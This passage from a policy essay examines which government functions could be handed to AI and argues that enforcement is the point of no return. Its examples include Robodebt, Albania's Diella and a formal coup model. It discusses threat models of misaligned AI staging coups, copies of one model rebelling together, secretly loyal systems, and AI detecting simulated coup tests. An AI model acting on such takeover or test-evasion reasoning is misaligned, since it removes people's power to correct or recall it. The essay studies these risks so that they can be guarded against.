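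Vaintrob gives three reasons not to wait. Regulators without AI may be too slow to understand what AI companies are doing. Groups with better AI could gain wealth and political influence that democratic institutions can't match. And a government that holds back now will probably adopt AI in a rush after a crisis, when the systems are more dangerous, fewer companies sell them, and agencies have less time to test them.

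The danger of a later rush to adopt AI is a good argument for starting with permits. An agency that has spent five years buying, testing and occasionally switching off a modest system will handle a powerful one better than an agency that has never used AI. Vaintrob acknowledges that steady adoption could instead make officials complacent, or make them want more automation than they can manage safely. A reader of *The AI Adoption Gap* on the Effective Altruism Forum still wanted a fuller discussion of the downsides, including the government's growing dependence on AI.

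Much of this argument supports using AI rather than handing functions over to it. A financial regulator's staff can oversee companies better by using AI to search for signs of market manipulation. But a regulator that lets an AI system choose which companies to investigate may come to rely on a product sold by a company it is supposed to regulate. Vaintrob warns that suppliers could use their position to evade oversight, and wants governments to hire enough technical staff to judge the products for themselves.

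### Two automated systems that went wrong

Governments have already had serious failures with automated administration. The two best-known cases, in Australia and the Netherlands, didn't involve modern AI, but they show how long a government can take to shut down a system that doesn't resist.

From 2015, an Australian government scheme that became known as Robodebt compared the income that people on benefits had reported with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for a longer period. The scheme spread this total evenly over the fortnights and treated any difference from the reported income as a possible debt.

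In a simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. A man earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses his job and claims the full benefit for 13 fortnights. He owes nothing, but averaging his income over the year makes it look as if he earned A$1,000 every fortnight, which would have entitled him to only A$50. The system calculates that he owes A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850. He then has to disprove this, perhaps with payslips from years ago.

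Australia's Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected roughly A$751 million of this, which it refunded.

Government lawyers warned in 2014 that the averaging method would need a change in the law. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled several times that averaging couldn't prove a debt, but the government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, more than four years after the scheme started, as it conceded a test case that legal aid lawyers had brought for Deanna Amato. Refunds followed in 2020, while a class action was under way.

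In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, or made them repay a whole year's childcare benefit over a small mistake such as a missing signature. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, a statistical model helped choose which applications officials would examine, and the Dutch data protection authority later found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory. Automation was only part of the problem, because much of the harm came from harsh rules and the officials who applied them.

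The harsh recoveries began in the mid-2000s. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017, but the country's highest administrative court didn't abandon its strict reading of the law until October 2019. Journalists, a few members of parliament and the parents' lawyers kept pressing for action, and the government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000, a total of at least €1.2 billion.

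These cases weaken the argument that errors in administration are small. The average Robodebt claim was about A$4,000 per person, but one bad formula produced hundreds of thousands of them. A careless clerk harms only the people whose cases they handle. An AI system that replaces every clerk may make fewer mistakes, but it can repeat the same one in every office at once.

Officials in both governments could have switched off the software at any time, and staff could still have assessed claims by hand. But it took years for the people in charge to agree that something was wrong. They finally did so because courts, journalists and lawyers had their own evidence and didn't answer to the agency.

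Modern AI could make such a failure either easier or harder to correct. A good system might have detected that averaging made no sense for people with irregular work, and it could help applicants appeal. But a lawyer could explain Robodebt's mistake to a judge in a minute, while an AI system that weighs each applicant's circumstances may treat similar people differently for reasons that nobody can reconstruct.

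### What have governments delegated so far?

In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported that Diella would oversee all public procurement, and that Rama promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption".

In practice, Diella seems to do much less. It had started earlier that year as a chatbot that helped citizens use the government's website. McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* noted that the government would not leave procurement to Diella alone. Almost a year after the appointment, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported only that Diella would "eventually" help monitor purchases and evaluate tenders. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert,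 told the German broadcaster DW that there was no public evidence that Diella made decisions autonomously.

Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group. They placed the agency's director and deputy under house arrest, according to Koha's *Shqipëria krijoi Diellën për ta luftuar korrupsionin*. Automation might move corruption from the officials who award contracts to those who control the software, because the people who choose its data and write its instructions can still take bribes.

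Diella is still subject to ordinary institutions. Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice Diella uses, sued the government because she had agreed only to a virtual assistant. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reported that a court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let Bisha's case proceed. By September 2026, Rama's stated position was far from the idea of an AI minister in charge of all procurement. He told the United Nations that every decision affecting the public must have a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person behind it, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

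In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates said it would use AI to help draft and revise laws, and that it expected this to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. Two months later, it said that a "National AI System" would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. These announcements don't establish how often ministers follow the system's advice or how much of an AI-written draft changes before it becomes law, both of which matter more than whether the system has a seat in the cabinet.

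A less famous part of Albania's plan could matter more than the AI minister. *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member*, by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, describes 83 AI assistants, each serving one member of parliament, which the government expected to have working by the end of 2026. They would record debates, brief members on what they had missed and suggest how to respond. Members would still cast all the votes, but the assistants would influence what members knew when voting.

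### Who controls the briefing?

Chinese emperors had a similar problem with their human officials. An emperor had the final word on everything but couldn't read every report from a huge country. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how emperors of the Tang dynasty, after a major rebellion, began to send urgent military orders through palace eunuchs because the regular bureaucracy was too slow. The eunuchs started as messengers but over time gained the authority to put some reports ahead of others. This influenced which problems the emperor treated as urgent, sometimes without the eunuchs falsifying anything.

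Niu thinks AI systems that search, rank and summarise documents could gain power in the same way. Suppose an AI system prepares a briefing that includes three of ten possible policies. The minister chooses freely among the three, but the system has already rejected the other seven. She could ask her staff to reconstruct the evidence, which might take days, or approve a well-written draft in minutes. If the drafts are usually good, approving them is a reasonable habit, and eventually nobody checks the evidence behind them.

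Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that more capable and digitised states had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for growth in their AI industries. Efficient governments may deal with failures internally, so that the public never hears of them, or they may have fewer failures. Niu presents the comparison as a check on whether the theory is plausible, and it can't support much more than that.

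An honest adviser can have the same effect. *Types of Handoff to AIs* recalls the ending of *AI 2027* in which people formally stay in charge. An aligned AI system negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and the human committee overseeing it doesn't object. Whenever members objected in the past, the system patiently explained why they were wrong, and they came to agree. Accepting the treaty may well be right, but the committee's approval is no longer an independent check.

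Niu suggests keeping records of the evidence an AI system shows and omits, requiring a pause before important approvals, and giving officials a formal way to dissent. A government could also ask a separate human team to prepare its own briefings on randomly selected questions. If the team keeps finding important options the AI system left out, ministers have reason to worry.

### Should AI make the most important decisions?

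In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026), then a visiting scholar at Forethought, argues that in the best future AI systems would make most high-stakes decisions rather than only advise on them. The writer expects these systems to become more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to govern a world that changes very quickly.

He doesn't think it would be enough for wise AI systems to advise human leaders. He compares this to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, which wouldn't make Carlsen play better. People also tend to ignore moral advice they find inconvenient, so leaders would be most likely to reject the AI systems' advice where their moral errors were worst. He points out that almost every past society did things we now consider terrible, and doubts that ours is an exception.

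Before people hand over most critical decisions, he wants AI systems to meet six conditions:

- There is strong evidence that they aren't scheming.
- They are good at moral philosophy and will change their minds for good reasons.
- They don't want to lock in their present values.
- Their preferences are coherent and stable, which he thinks is not yet true of current systems.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions in question, and vastly more intelligent than people before they take over most of them.
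- They have made good decisions where less was at stake, for example in running a company.

He also wants a period in which people make the most important decisions together with AI. His essay is mainly about whether to hand over, rather than when, but these conditions would put national government near the end of any sequence.

The trial in a company would be useful but limited. A company works under laws it didn't write, and it can be sued or go bankrupt. Success there would be good evidence that an AI system can manage people and money, but little evidence of what the same system would do with power over the courts. The trial therefore can't replace the separate evidence against scheming.

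He expects that even a gradual handoff will include some clear decisions, because people would eventually have to give AI control over the legal system. If he is right, people will be able to stop at that point and check the conditions. But judges could come to rely on AI-written drafts, and legislators on AI-written bills, without anyone voting to transfer control.

He also considers political rights for AI systems a promising route. Granting them the vote would be a clear decision, but it could be hard to undo. Suppose a country with 50 million human voters admits one million AI voters, and their number doubles each year. After six years there are 64 million AI voters, and people can no longer vote to reverse the decision without AI support. He would want a legal process for people to take power back, at least if the handoff came early, but that process would have to work without AI votes.

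The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, partly shares his impatience. *Types of Handoff to AIs* warns that handing over trust too early and decisions too late could create an awkward period in which AI systems are powerful enough to take over, but people still refuse to let them solve problems that the AIs would solve much better. The project isn't confident that such a period would be a mistake.

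Bentham's Bulldog is most worried about what people will lose by keeping bad human decision-makers, while the AI Futures Project also worries that AI systems will become able to take over before they deserve trust. Handing over small administrative decisions early would suit both. People would get some of the benefits of better decisions without giving the systems much that they could use to seize power, as long as the small decisions don't add up to a large one.

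### Can a state stop needing its citizens?

They might add up even if nobody intends it and no AI system is misaligned. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that elections are only one reason states pay attention to their people. States also need people's work and taxes, officials and soldiers who will carry out orders, and a population that mostly obeys the law without being forced. A government that needs educated workers has a reason to pay for schools. In South Korea and Taiwan, authoritarian governments invested in education and the rule of law, which helped bring about democracy two generations later.

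If AI systems do more of the work, the state depends less on its citizens. More of its revenue comes from AI companies and less from wages. AI systems replace officials, and later perhaps police and soldiers. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. The government faces fewer consequences for ignoring the public, so over time it does so more often.

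Each step towards handing government to AI is attractive because AI administration is cheaper and faster, AI officials don't take bribes, and a state that holds back may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues compare the resulting state to rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue and so can listen less to their citizens.

Citizens lose leverage over a government when it depends less on their taxes. As a hypothetical example, if workers' taxes provide 80% of a government's revenue and a quarter of workers join a tax strike, the government loses 20% of its income. If workers provide only 10%, the same strike costs it 2.5%. The strikers have the same legal rights in both cases, but in the second the government can wait for them to give up.

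The comparison with oil has its limits. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil revenues, perhaps because it was one before it found oil and still taxes its workers. Strong institutions may survive a lot of automation, but no state has yet had to manage without most of its citizens' labour.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind leave out organised opposition. He says they include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it, as if people would watch themselves lose power and do nothing. He expects conflict before or during the spread of AI, which could divert or reverse it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, similarly argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

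These objections are strongest in the early stages. A civil service union can stop the automation of an office while the government still needs the union's members to run it. Once AI has replaced them, a strike achieves nothing, and voters have only elections to rely on. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make opposition harder to organise. Jedlička is probably right that people will resist, but they will have to do so while the state still depends on them.

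This argument is about how much of the state's work people still do, so it's a weak objection to automating any particular office. A country whose permit offices use AI still needs its workers, teachers and judges. The risk grows as AI replaces more of the staff, partly because human officials can refuse or delay an unlawful order. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that nobody may be left to do this. Robodebt showed that human officials aren't a reliable safeguard, but their objections at least left evidence for the later investigation.

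### Taking each kind of work back

The four kinds of government work differ most in whether people would notice a fault and whether they could manage without the AI system.

| Work | Would people notice a fault? | Could they agree to act? | Could they still do the work? | Could they enforce the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine processing | Usually, through random checks and complaints | Yes, but perhaps only after years if refunds are expensive | Yes, if the office keeps some staff and a manual procedure | Yes, while people control the payments and records |
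| Deciding individual cases | Often, if applicants receive reasons and can appeal | Slowly, because each bad decision can look like an exception | Yes, but with long delays | Yes, through the courts |
| Advice to officials | Rarely, because nobody sees what the advice left out | With difficulty, if leaders agree with the advice | Only if leaders have other sources | Yes, by ignoring the advice |
| Making rules or policy | Perhaps only years later | With difficulty, because some people benefit from the rules | Yes, while legislators can still write laws themselves | Only while people control the courts, police and army |

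Routine processing is a good candidate for an early handoff, alongside running experiments and proposing software repairs. The main danger is that the office can no longer work without the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep its legal authority and physical access and still find it hard to intervene, because it has no workable alternative. Suppose an agency handles 10,000 claims a week with AI but has staff for only 1,000. If the AI is withdrawn, the backlog grows by 9,000 claims a week. The agency could avoid much of the harm by preparing and testing a simple emergency rule in advance, such as paying existing claimants the same amount as last month.

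For individual decisions, a government could let AI systems approve claims but send every proposed refusal to an official. A wrongful approval costs some money, while a wrongful refusal can make somebody lose their home. The official would need enough time and information to disagree with the system, or the refusals would soon become automatic too. This arrangement wouldn't suit cases such as gun licences, where a wrongful approval is the greater danger.

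In theory, advice is the easiest work to take back from AI, since a minister can stop consulting an AI adviser at any time. But she would still believe what it had told her, and might not know whom to ask instead. Governments should therefore keep human advisers with their own sources of information in case they need them, even if the AI system usually gives better advice.

Rule-making should be handed over much later, although AI systems can help draft rules that legislators understand and are free to rewrite. A parliament could make AI-drafted rules expire after a few years unless its members vote to renew them, so that a bad rule wouldn't survive just because they couldn't agree to repeal it. The laws on who may inspect, replace or shut down an AI system need stronger protection, because a mistake in them could weaken people's power to take back every other function.

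## Why might handing over enforcement be the point of no return?

Suppose an AI system runs a country's tax office and the minister orders it to stop. If it carries on, she can go to court, and the court can send officers to the building where its computers are. If somebody bars the door, the police can break it down, and if the police are too weak, the government can send soldiers. The government can back up each step with a stronger one until it reaches the soldiers, because it has no stronger force to send.

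The case for treating enforcement differently from every other function starts from this chain:

1. To take a function back from an AI system that resists, somebody must be able to compel it to stop.
2. While people hold the power to compel, they can take back any other function, provided they notice the problem, agree to act and can manage without the system.
3. Once AI systems hold that power, people can no longer compel them to do anything.
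4. This includes giving up enforcement itself, because people have no second, stronger force with which to take back the first.
5. Every later recall, of any function, therefore needs the AI systems' consent, so people have passed the point of no return.

The argument doesn't assume that the AI systems would refuse to give up enforcement. Well-aligned systems would step down when asked, and people might never learn that they had depended on the systems' willingness to do so. But people need to be able to recall untrustworthy systems too, and a recall that depends on the systems' cooperation wouldn't work on those.

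Handing over enforcement also weakens people's ability to take back functions they handed over long before. As the earlier illustration showed, people can accept a much more dangerous system if they can probably take the function back. A state might sensibly hand over its tax office and laboratories on that basis, then give the same systems its police and army. Leaving the tax office and laboratories to those systems could become too risky that day, even though nothing in either had changed.

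### Sword, purse and judgment

In *Federalist 78* (1788), Alexander Hamilton defended the proposed US Constitution against people who feared its judges, who would serve for life. He argued that the courts would always be the least dangerous branch. The executive holds the sword, and the legislature controls the purse and makes the rules. The courts have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and depend on the executive even to carry out their rulings.

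In Hamilton's terms, an AI system that does research or advises a minister offers judgment, which people can ignore, while one that sets budgets controls the purse and one that commands the police holds the sword. This comparison understates the power of advisers, since a government that always follows one has given away most of its decisions. But a minister can stop listening to an adviser without anyone's permission, whereas she can't refuse to obey police sent by an AI to arrest her.

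Congress's control of funding, which Hamilton called the purse, was also meant to restrain the executive's use of force. Under the Constitution, Congress cannot fund an army for more than two years at a time, so it can disband one by not renewing the funding, because unpaid soldiers go home. An AI force draws no wages, so once a state has bought the machines, cutting off funding could take a long time to have any effect.

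The American political scientist Peter Feaver treats civilians as employers and the armed forces as employees whose work is hard to watch. Officers may obey or quietly follow their own preferences, depending on how closely civilians monitor them and whether they expect punishment. The theory suits the United States, where a dismissed general leaves his office. *Agency Theory*, an article on applying Feaver's ideas in Africa, says he doubts the theory is much use where armies have no settled habit of submitting to civilians and coups are a real danger. The article defends the theory as a tool of analysis even there.

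Feaver's doubt matters here because a government can punish its army only if enough of the army accepts the punishment. Where soldiers have the habit of accepting it, that habit usually took generations to form. Nobody yet knows whether training can give AI systems an equally firm one.

Civilians can also lose control of the military without a coup or any threat from officers. *Erosion by Deference* (2021), a study of the Trump presidency with further evidence from the Clinton and George W. Bush administrations, argues that leaders weaken civilian control when they delegate policymaking to military officers. One motive it investigates is leaders' desire to raise their approval. A government whose AI systems defended it well would face a similar temptation to let them decide what was worth defending. Giving in would turn a trust handoff into a decision handoff as well.

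### Guards strong enough to overthrow the ruler

An army that can defeat a state's enemies can usually defeat its government as well. Besley and Robinson's *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes* (2010) models how a government that knows this builds its army. The ruler can buy loyalty with high enough wages, but if groups in society are competing hard over public money, she can't credibly promise to keep paying. She then chooses a smaller army, which poses no threat to her but is weaker against everyone else.

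In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) object that no coup ever happens in that model, even though coups account for more than two-thirds of unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. They leave the wage problem out of their own model and ask when a general would want to rebel.

A ruler picks a general and gives him an army. Its strength, *S*, combines the general's competence with his resources. The general either stays loyal or attempts a coup, and whoever is then in power must face an outside threat of size *T*. The ruler's own guards have a strength of 1, so a coup succeeds with probability *S*/(*S* + 1), and the army defeats the threat with probability *S*/(*S* + *T*). Ruling is worth 1 to the general, his present position is worth *b*, and defeat by the guards or the outside threat leaves him with nothing. Attempting a coup reduces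 his payoff by *c*.

The model assumes that every general would rather be ruler if he could be sure of success (*b* + *c* < 1), that the same resources serve equally well against the enemy and the government, and that the threat remains after a coup. The general stays loyal if he expects at least as much from loyalty as from a coup:

*b* × *S*/(*S* + *T*) ≥ *S*/(*S* + 1) × *S*/(*S* + *T*) − *c*.

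Rearranged, this means that he is loyal if

*T* ≥ (*S*/*c*) × [*S*/(*S* + 1) − *b* − *c*].

A bigger threat therefore makes a coup *less* attractive, because the general would have to face that threat himself after taking power. The table shows this for an army of strength 4, using the values from McMahon and Slantchev's graphs (*b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.30).

| | Threat of size 1 | Threat of size 4 |
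|---|---|---|
| Chance that the army defeats the threat | 80% | 50% |
| General's expected gain from loyalty | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| General's expected gain from a coup | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| What he does | Rebels | Stays loyal |

If the ruler knows how large the threat is, she can always choose an army that will stay loyal. Against a threat of 4, an army will stay loyal up to a strength of about 4.5, so she can choose the best army for the money, which has a strength of 4. Against a threat of 1, the best army for the money would have a strength of 3, but an army will stay loyal only up to about 2.2. Settling for the weaker army lowers her chance of defeating the threat from 75% to 69%.

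In McMahon and Slantchev's model, coups occur when only the general knows the size of the threat. A ruler who prepares for a threat of 4 when it is really 1 builds an army that will overthrow her. If she makes the opposite mistake, her army stays loyal but has only a 35% chance against the larger enemy. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that the danger to rulers comes from uncertainty about threats, not from the threats themselves. They cite studies that found coups are less common during wars and crises, when everybody can see the danger. That fits their model, but there are other explanations, such as an army at the front having fewer chances to seize the capital.

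### How an AI force would differ from an army

On this model, a government with a dangerous rival could safely build a strong guardian, since the rival would keep the guardian loyal. But this may not justify handing enforcement to AI because of outside risk. The general stays loyal because he fears failure and shares the danger, and an AI system may do neither.

A human plotter who fails may go to prison or be shot, but a misaligned AI system with copies elsewhere might lose very little. If the cost of a coup falls from 0.30 to 0.05, the army of strength 4 stays loyal only if the threat is at least 40. Against a threat of 4, the strongest army the ruler could then safely allow would only match her own guards, and it would have a 20% chance of saving her. Some dangers to the country would also pose no danger to an AI guardian. An engineered virus, for example, could threaten every citizen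 without threatening any software.

AI systems also don't need pay. This removes the problem Besley and Robinson describe, because a ruler who owes no wages can't break her promise to pay them, but it also removes one way to secure loyalty. McMahon and Slantchev expect rulers to choose generals from groups that already do well under the regime, which raises *b*. An aligned AI system would be like a general whose *b* is 1, with no reason to rebel at any strength. If training has failed to align the system, people can't secure its loyalty with a salary, and they may not know what else to offer.

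The ruler in the model knows her general's abilities and his background. A government that buys AI systems from a company knows much less about them, because the company's staff trained them, perhaps with help from earlier AI systems that had their own aims for their successors. Even if the systems are perfectly loyal, the government can't be sure they are loyal to it.

McMahon and Slantchev deliberately leave out how a coup is organised, but note that plotters must find allies, keep the plan secret and deal with units that haven't joined. If a coup needs ten commanders, and each independently has a 50% chance of being willing, the chance that all ten are willing is about one in 1,000. If the ten are instead copies of one AI model in the same situation, and there is a 50% chance that the model would rebel, the chance that all ten would rebel is close to one in two. The copies might not need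 to communicate, since each could work out what the others would do.

An AI guardian would probably also know much more than the government about outside threats, because it would run the satellites and read the intercepted messages. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, coups happen precisely when a general has this kind of advantage over the ruler, and the problem shrinks as the ruler's estimate of the threat approaches the general's. That is a good reason for a government to keep human analysts whose information doesn't come from the systems that defend it.

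AI has one advantage over human officers, which is that an army can put an AI system through a thousand simulated coups before relying on it, and can inspect its internal workings. How much this helps depends on whether the system can detect that it is in a simulation, and on how closely the simulation resembles a real chance to seize power. Making the simulation realistic may be harder than keeping the system from detecting it, because nobody has observed an AI system with a real chance to seize power.

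### When nobody can refuse an order

AI systems could also be dangerous by obeying too well. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs people to close the parliament, arrest the judges and guard the television stations. Any of these people may refuse, stall or call a journalist.

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Legislators got in anyway and voted within hours to end martial law, which was a recall of sorts. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the vote's success partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

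Soldiers and officials can refuse a leader's orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove this protection, because a leader who replaces them with AI systems loyal to him no longer needs their cooperation. Davidson and his co-authors also worry that somebody could train systems to be secretly loyal to him while appearing to serve the state, and that a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup.

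Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, extends the point to institutions in general. Companies, governments and armies all need people to keep working for them, so they fail if enough people leave. Some who stay may become whistleblowers. Fisher warns that after full automation, power may rest with the leaders alone.

Fisher also believes that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even under a direct order, but refusal is an unreliable check. In 1989 a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but other units went and killed hundreds of people, at least. The possibility of refusal still has some value before anyone gives an order, because a leader can't be sure who will refuse and may die if his coup fails.

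An obedient AI army would give its leader control over any recall. He could switch the systems off whenever he liked, but courts, legislators and voters would lose the power to remove him or to take back any function he wanted AI to keep. It would make little practical difference to them that the machines were perfectly aligned with him.

Corrigible AI may not make enforcement safe to hand over. A system that accepts every instruction from the person in charge would also carry out a tyrant's orders. One that judges orders for itself might protect the public from a tyrant, but it might also misjudge a lawful order to stand down. Refusing abusive orders is partly compatible with remaining under human control, since an AI system could refuse to fire on a crowd while still letting people switch it off. Somebody would still have to decide who has the authority to switch it off.

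A human coup could also turn into an AI takeover. One commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* argued that attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI systems to seize power, because the plotter would have to trust the AI to take over and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. The commenter added that if the AI systems took over a country and then handed it to the plotter as instructed, that would at least be some evidence that alignment was working.

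### Could people lose control earlier?

One objection to the argument is that it focuses on the wrong function. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 commands no army at the moment that *Types of Handoff to AIs* calls the point of no return. A government that kept AI out of its police and army but let it do research might find that it had already taken the important step.

However, the company can still shut Agent-4 down at that point, as it does in the scenario's other ending, because Agent-4 and its successors haven't yet acquired the means to resist. A takeover has become likely, but a recall is still possible, and that matters most to the people deciding whether to cut the power, even if the difference may seem small in hindsight.

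The objection is right, though, that the AI systems in the numbered argument could hold the power to compel without anyone giving it to them. A research system could design weapons that people don't know how to counter. A system skilled at breaking into networks could take control of weapons that other people thought were theirs. A state could require a human to fire every weapon and still lose control of its forces, if AI systems had taken over the communications that carried the orders or the software that aimed the weapons.

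So a ban on handing over enforcement isn't enough for people to keep that power. They would also have to monitor what AI systems could take without permission. The order in which people hand over the earlier functions therefore matters more, because a system that has access to many networks and helps design its successors is closer to being able to take over enforcement.

Even while people control enforcement, a recall can fail because they don't notice a fault or don't agree to act on it. But a leaked document or an accident may later inform them or change enough minds, and they can then use their soldiers to enforce a recall. If they have already handed over enforcement, they could understand the problem fully and still be unable to fix it.

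### Who would repair the drones?

Weapons need electricity, fuel, ammunition and spare parts, and for now people supply nearly all of them. Even an AI system that commanded every drone in a country couldn't keep them flying for more than a few weeks if nobody made batteries. People could perhaps take enforcement back by refusing to work.

In the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, troops led by opponents of the German republic marched into Berlin and took over the government's buildings. The regular army wouldn't fire on them, and the ministers fled. But workers went on a general strike, civil servants refused to cooperate, and the central bank wouldn't release money to the new rulers. The plotters couldn't run the city by force alone, and the coup collapsed in four days.

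This is a good objection to the idea that control passes permanently on the day an AI system gets the weapons. It implies that the handover is irreversible only if the force can also last without people's help. Two things weaken the objection, though.

An armed force can compel its own suppliers. Armies have always seized food and fuel, and power station engineers may keep working if refusing would endanger their families. In Berlin, too many people were on strike for the plotters to force them all to work, but a modern force might depend on far fewer workers. A strike also hurts the strikers. If the machines have two months of fuel and cutting the electricity stops a city's water pumps, the city will probably give in first.

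Automated enforcers would also depend less on people as automation proceeds. Once robots can mine, build and repair, people would have nothing to withhold, just as a state that no longer needs workers' taxes can ignore a tax strike. So it is safer to hand over enforcement while people still provide most of the supplies. But governments that would automate their armies because a rival might do it faster would want to automate the factories that supply them for the same reason.

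### Aren't people already at the mercy of armies?

People already depend on groups that could overthrow them, as Onni observed about a company's employees. This is even clearer with soldiers. Any serious army could arrest its country's government within hours, yet people in most democracies don't worry about it. If depending on an armed group were a point of no return, most countries would have passed it centuries ago.

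McMahon and Slantchev cite a count of 260 coups between 1919 and 2004, nearly 9% of all changes of leader in the period. Most of these coups were reversible in time. Soldiers had parents and neighbours among the people they ruled, and military rulers grew old, quarrelled with one another, lost wars, ran out of money or went back to barracks because they disliked governing.

That record partly supports the objection, because people have often recovered power from armed men who didn't want to give it up. But most of the ways they did so depended on the rulers being human. An AI force wouldn't age, copies of one model would be less likely to turn on each other, and the force might not tire of governing. The comparison with armies would help estimate when AI rule would end only if something similar weakened it.

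Onni's preferred question, whether one AI system holds power or many competing systems do, is more useful here than the comparison. McMahon and Slantchev's formula roughly shows how much the answer matters. Suppose AI systems command 60% of a country's force and people command 40%. If all the systems rebel together, people have a 40% chance of winning. If two unrelated models each command 30% and only one rebels, people and the loyal model together have a 70% chance.

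Splitting the force helps only if the two models wouldn't rebel together. Different companies train their models on much of the same material, and two misaligned systems might prefer sharing the country to fighting over it. Still, people have long kept armies in check by dividing them, and the fact that AI soldiers are easier to copy than human ones is a reason to keep doing so.

### Is human rule any easier to reverse?

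Bentham's Bulldog makes the most radical objection. Critics of a handoff warn that people can't reverse it and should wait until they are sure. He replies that the same argument applies to leaving power with people. They could hand power to AI later, but AI could also hold it for a while and then return it. He doesn't find it obvious that starting with people in power is less risky, since people have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods.

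Neither human rule nor AI rule reverses itself, because whoever controls the force has to agree to the change. Slaves couldn't revoke slavery, and for most of history subjects couldn't dismiss their kings. A dictator with an obedient AI army could make human rule as permanent as the AI rule that critics fear.

The danger of war also supports his argument. A commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs* doubted that people can be trusted with weapons of mass destruction in the long term, because the weapons keep getting stronger and the risks add up over centuries. If the risk were 0.3% a year, a made-up figure, the chance of a catastrophe over 300 years would be about 59%, and no later generation could reverse the catastrophe either.

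But the same risk comes to only about 3% over ten years. So the commenter's argument, though a serious objection to keeping every weapon in human hands forever, is a weak objection to waiting a decade to find out whether AI systems can be trusted with them. Bentham's Bulldog also wants strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming before people hand over most critical decisions. His symmetry applies once that evidence exists, while the enforcement argument is mostly about what to do before then.

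Human rule has also been easier to change than his comparison suggests because, as Davidson and Fisher both note, rulers have needed other people to carry out their orders. Slavery ended in many countries because some people with power turned against it, and kings lost their thrones when soldiers stopped defending them. Power has usually been shared among many people, who could be persuaded, divided or outvoted. AI enforcement under a single command would remove this advantage, whether the commander was a person or a machine.

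Bentham's Bulldog also suggests training AI systems to worry about lock-in, and he finds that current models, when asked, are more concerned about it than most people. A system that sincerely cared about keeping people's options open would be a far better enforcer than one that didn't. However, only the systems being dismissed could enforce the legal process he wants for taking power back, so it would work only if they were willing to comply.

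Some people would want an enforcer that nobody could dismiss. *Types of Handoff to AIs* suggests that the United States and China might use AI to enforce an agreement to respect each other's sovereignty in perpetuity, because neither can trust the other's people to keep their word. If the United States could dismiss the enforcer on its own, China would gain little from the agreement. Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni describe a similar commitment involving human armies: a government fighting rebels may have to build a larger army than the war needs, as a commitment not to reform the military later. In both cases, people make a promise believable by giving up the power to break it. They need to be sure they can trust the enforcer or army beforehand, because the same commitment makes it hard to remove.

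### How much force is too much?

A government could hand over *some* enforcement to AI and still take it back. If a city let AI systems issue fines and clamp badly parked cars, and they started clamping ambulances, the police could cut off the clamps. Even an armed AI system could be recalled without much difficulty if it guarded one warehouse and a human army stood outside.

The claim holds for a narrower case. People can no longer recall AI systems that would act together, could defeat everything that people and any still loyal AI systems could send against them, and could keep going without people's work. If the systems wouldn't act together, people can use some of them against the others. If they would act together but are too weak to win a fight, people can defeat them. If they would win but still need human engineers, people can try to hold out until the systems run out of fuel. All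 of this applies whether a government gave them the force or they took it.

A similar claim holds for a small group of people with obedient AI systems. The systems don't have to agree with each other, because they follow the same commander. This danger could arrive sooner, because it requires only a leader who wants to stay in power and a force that obeys him, even if no AI is misaligned.

A state could meet these conditions without ever deciding to. It might replace retiring police units and ageing squadrons with machines, buy all the machines from the cheapest supplier, and automate the repair depots a few years later. Each purchase would be easy to justify, and each could be cancelled on its own while enough human units remained. Counting how many functions the state has handed over wouldn't reveal the danger. At every purchase, officials would have to ask who would switch off the supplier's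 machines if they all refused an order at the same time.

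## How much enforcement power do AI systems hold today?

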